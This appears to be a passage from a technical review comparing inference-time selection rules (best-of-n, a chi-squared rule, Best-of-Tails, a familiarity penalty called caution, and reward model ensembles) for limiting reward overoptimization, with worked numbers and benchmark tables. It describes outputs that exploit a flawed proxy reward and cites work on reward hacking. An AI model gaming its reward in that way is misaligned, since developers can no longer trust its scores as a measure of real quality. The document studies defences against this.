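Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply a chi-squared penalty without any training. The optimal policy gives an output with proxy reward r a density ratio of

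(r − λ)/β, or zero if r is below λ.

Here β is the penalty strength, and the threshold λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio rises in a straight line with the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. The algorithm approximates this policy in three steps:

1. Draw n outputs, score them, and find the λ for which their ratios average 1.
2. Draw a second batch. Accept each output in turn with a probability equal to its ratio divided by the largest possible ratio.
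3. Return the first accepted output. If the rule accepts none, return one more random sample.

If rewards run from 0 to R, the chi-squared policy's density ratio can't exceed 1 + R/β. For scores that span 5 points, this limit is 11 at β = 0.5, compared with about 22,000 for the KL-regularized policy. In the ten-summary example with β = 1, the chi-squared policy returns the exploit 4.3% of the time and has an average true reward of 2.30. Raising the exploit's proxy reward from 5 to 8 increases its share only to 7.2%, while the same change increased its share under the KL-regularized policy from 14% to 77%.

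Huang and colleagues measure the reward model's error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward over the base policy's outputs. Their measure of coverage, C, is the average density ratio of a comparison policy over the outputs it produces. If the base policy is right 10% of the time, a policy that keeps only its right answers has C = 10. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfalls from the comparison policy's true reward are at most

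- best-of-n: C/n + ε√n
- chi-squared rule with the best β: ε√C

The C/n term shrinks as n grows because the samples become more likely to include a good answer. The ε√n term grows because best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by up to n, which amplifies the effect of the reward model's errors. At the best n, the total is about (Cε²)^(1/3). With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the total is about 0.10, compared with 0.03 for the chi-squared rule.

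No algorithm can guarantee a shortfall much smaller than ε√C. If the base policy is right only once in a million attempts, C is a million. With ε = 0.01, ε√C is then 10, so no selection rule can give a useful guarantee of how far it will fall short of a policy that is always right.

For any fixed β, the chi-squared rule's guarantee holds for every large enough n. As n grows, true reward can still fall toward the guaranteed level, but not below it. The best β is about ε/√C, a value developers don't know.

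Best-of-n has a comparable guarantee under a stronger assumption about coverage. If none of the comparison policy's density ratios exceeds C∞, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves about ε√C∞. On tasks where answers are simply right or wrong, a comparison policy that gives only right answers, in the same proportions as the base policy, has the same density ratio for each of them, so C∞ equals C. The chi-squared rule therefore has little theoretical advantage over well-tuned best-of-n on such tasks.

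The experiments fit this account. On GSM8K with the OASST reward model, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while the chi-squared rule's levelled off. But Yu and colleagues observe that the chi-squared rule seldom beat best-of-n with a well-tuned n, and Sriraman and Block make the same criticism. Adam Block co-wrote all three papers, so he is partly reassessing his own work.

### The same flaw under five rules

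An earlier example shows how much the choice of selection rule matters. In it, a response's true reward equals its score quantile up to the 99th percentile and is 0 above that, so the base policy averages 0.49. The table compares the rules at their best settings, with quantiles as scores. Every rule except best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson can draw as many samples as it needs.

| Rule | Largest density ratio | Average true reward | Average true reward if the largest ratio is ten times higher |
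|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 10 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Soft best-of-n | 10.5 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 10.5 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Chi-squared rule | 8.2 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Random choice from the top fraction | 7.1 | 0.86 | 0.29 |

Random choice does best here because the flaw is at the very top of the ranking, where the other rules put the most weight. The order of the rules could change if the flaw were elsewhere. The last column matters more in practice, because there every rule does worse than the base policy when its selection is ten times too strong. The strength therefore still needs to be chosen well, even when it is separate from n.

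### Adapting to each prompt's scores

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the selection rule for each prompt. When very few outputs score near the maximum, the method weights outputs exponentially, as soft best-of-n does. When many do, it uses milder, linear weights. Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" to mean that many scores are near the maximum, which is different from the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier.

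The method has four steps:

1. Draw n outputs and scale their scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Take the top K scores, where K is about √n. For each one, divide the gap between 1 and the next score below the top K by the gap between 1 and that score. The average logarithm of these ratios is the tail estimate κ.
3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a chosen constant. This puts α between 1 and 2.
4. Return an output with a probability proportional to [1 + (α − 1) · score/T]^(1/(α−1)).

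In the assumed model of the scores, the probability that an output scores within 0.01 of the maximum is 0.01^(1/κ), which is 10% at κ = 2 but only 1 in 100 million at κ = 0.25. As α approaches 1, the weights approach exp(score/T), and at α = 2 they are linear in the score.

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with three base policies, four reward models and up to 1,024 samples. They also tested it on general instructions, with another reward model as the judge. In their plots, the true reward from ordinary and soft best-of-n eventually declined, and the linear rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher true reward than the linear rule and did not decline.

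The comparison may not be a fair test of the chi-squared rule. Hsu and colleagues' formula for the rule leaves out the threshold λ, so each output's weight is proportional to its score, and an output that scores 0.9 gets only 1.125 times the weight of one that scores 0.8. If their experiments used this formula, their baseline favored high-scoring outputs much less strongly than Huang and colleagues' algorithm does.

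A more basic problem is that κ depends only on proxy scores, which can't show whether the high-scoring responses are good. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict failures from the spread of the top scores, they did worse than guessing. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge other limits: the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples, scores that form several clusters can make it misleading, and developers have to validate K and κ₀.

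### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

Yu and colleagues' method, called caution, lowers the scores of outputs unlike those the base policy usually writes. It has three steps:

1. Sample answers from the base policy to a set of training prompts. These answers don't need labels.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for each answer.
3. For new outputs, subtract a multiple of the network's squared prediction error from the proxy reward, and return the output with the highest result.

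The small network predicts familiar kinds of text better than unfamiliar kinds, so its error measures how unusual an output is. Yu and colleagues trained it only on GSM8K answers but used it on all three benchmarks. The table gives accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
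| Reward model with the penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty added 3.3 points at the best n and 9.6 points at 512 samples. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative and compares the new method's peak with the old method's result at 512 samples.

On the other two benchmarks, selecting responses by the penalty alone worked better than combining it with the reward model. Familiarity was a better guide there than a failing reward model, but this is weak evidence that the penalty can correct such a model. Formatting may also explain some of the gain and part of the reward model's decline.

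When Yu and colleagues trained the small network to predict random features instead of the reward model's, accuracy at 512 samples fell from 81.0% to 74.9% at the same penalty strength. A more accurate predictor worked slightly worse, apparently because it also predicted unusual outputs well. Their proof that caution improves on best-of-n covers only a simplified case with linear rewards.

The method still returns the highest-scoring answer, so the density ratio can still be as high as n. The penalty is small for an exploit that resembles ordinary answers and may be large for an answer that is original and correct.

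### Combining several reward models

An older way to detect doubtful scores is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

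Suppose three reward models give an exploit scores of 5, 5 and 1, and all give an honest answer a score of 3. Selecting by the mean returns the exploit, which has a mean of 3.67. The two conservative rules return the honest answer, which scores 3 under both, because the exploit's minimum is 1 and its mean minus half the variance is 1.89.

The conservative rules showed no overoptimization in best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, even when the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels. The mean did overoptimize with the flipped labels. All three rules achieved higher final gold scores than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. The gains persisted when the reward models were nearly as large as the policy.

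Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance substantially.

Ensembles can't detect an error that all of their members share. For example, reward models trained on the same data from the same pretrained model may all learn to favour long answers. *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) describes this limitation.

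Caution can be seen as a less compute-intensive successor to ensembles, since it replaces the extra reward models with one small network. It lowers the score when an output is unusual, whereas an ensemble lowers it when the reward models disagree. These penalties can differ because reward models may agree on an unusual output or disagree on one that looks ordinary.

### What each method needs and gives up

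| Method | Extra requirements | What the developer must set | Cost when the reward model is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the top k of n | none | k/n | quality levels off below that of best-of-n |
| Soft best-of-n | per-prompt quantiles, for a fixed ceiling | temperature | sometimes returns a lower scorer |
| HedgeTune | outputs with trusted labels | nothing, once it has labels | little, if the labels are representative |
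| Chi-squared rule | bounded scores and a second batch of samples | β | gains level off early |
| Best-of-Tails | at least 50 samples per prompt | temperature, K and κ₀ | less than for the linear rule in its own tests |
| Caution | unlabelled answers and a small network | penalty strength | may reject good but unusual answers |
| Ensemble | several reward models | nothing for the minimum, a multiplier for the variance | more computation, and the minimum can be too conservative |

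Most of these settings are hard to choose without some measure of true quality. A developer who has such a measure can also use it to tune n, and well-tuned best-of-n has been hard to outperform. The modified rules are more attractive when the same n must be used for very different prompts, or when the failure the developer fears is too rare to appear in labelled data.

A fixed ceiling on the density ratio is the most dependable protection against rare failures, because it holds even if the reward model has errors nobody has measured. Choosing at random from the top k of n samples sets a ceiling of n/k without extra models. Ranking the samples by a better score, such as the minimum from an ensemble, would also remove some exploits from the top k while keeping the same ceiling for the rest.
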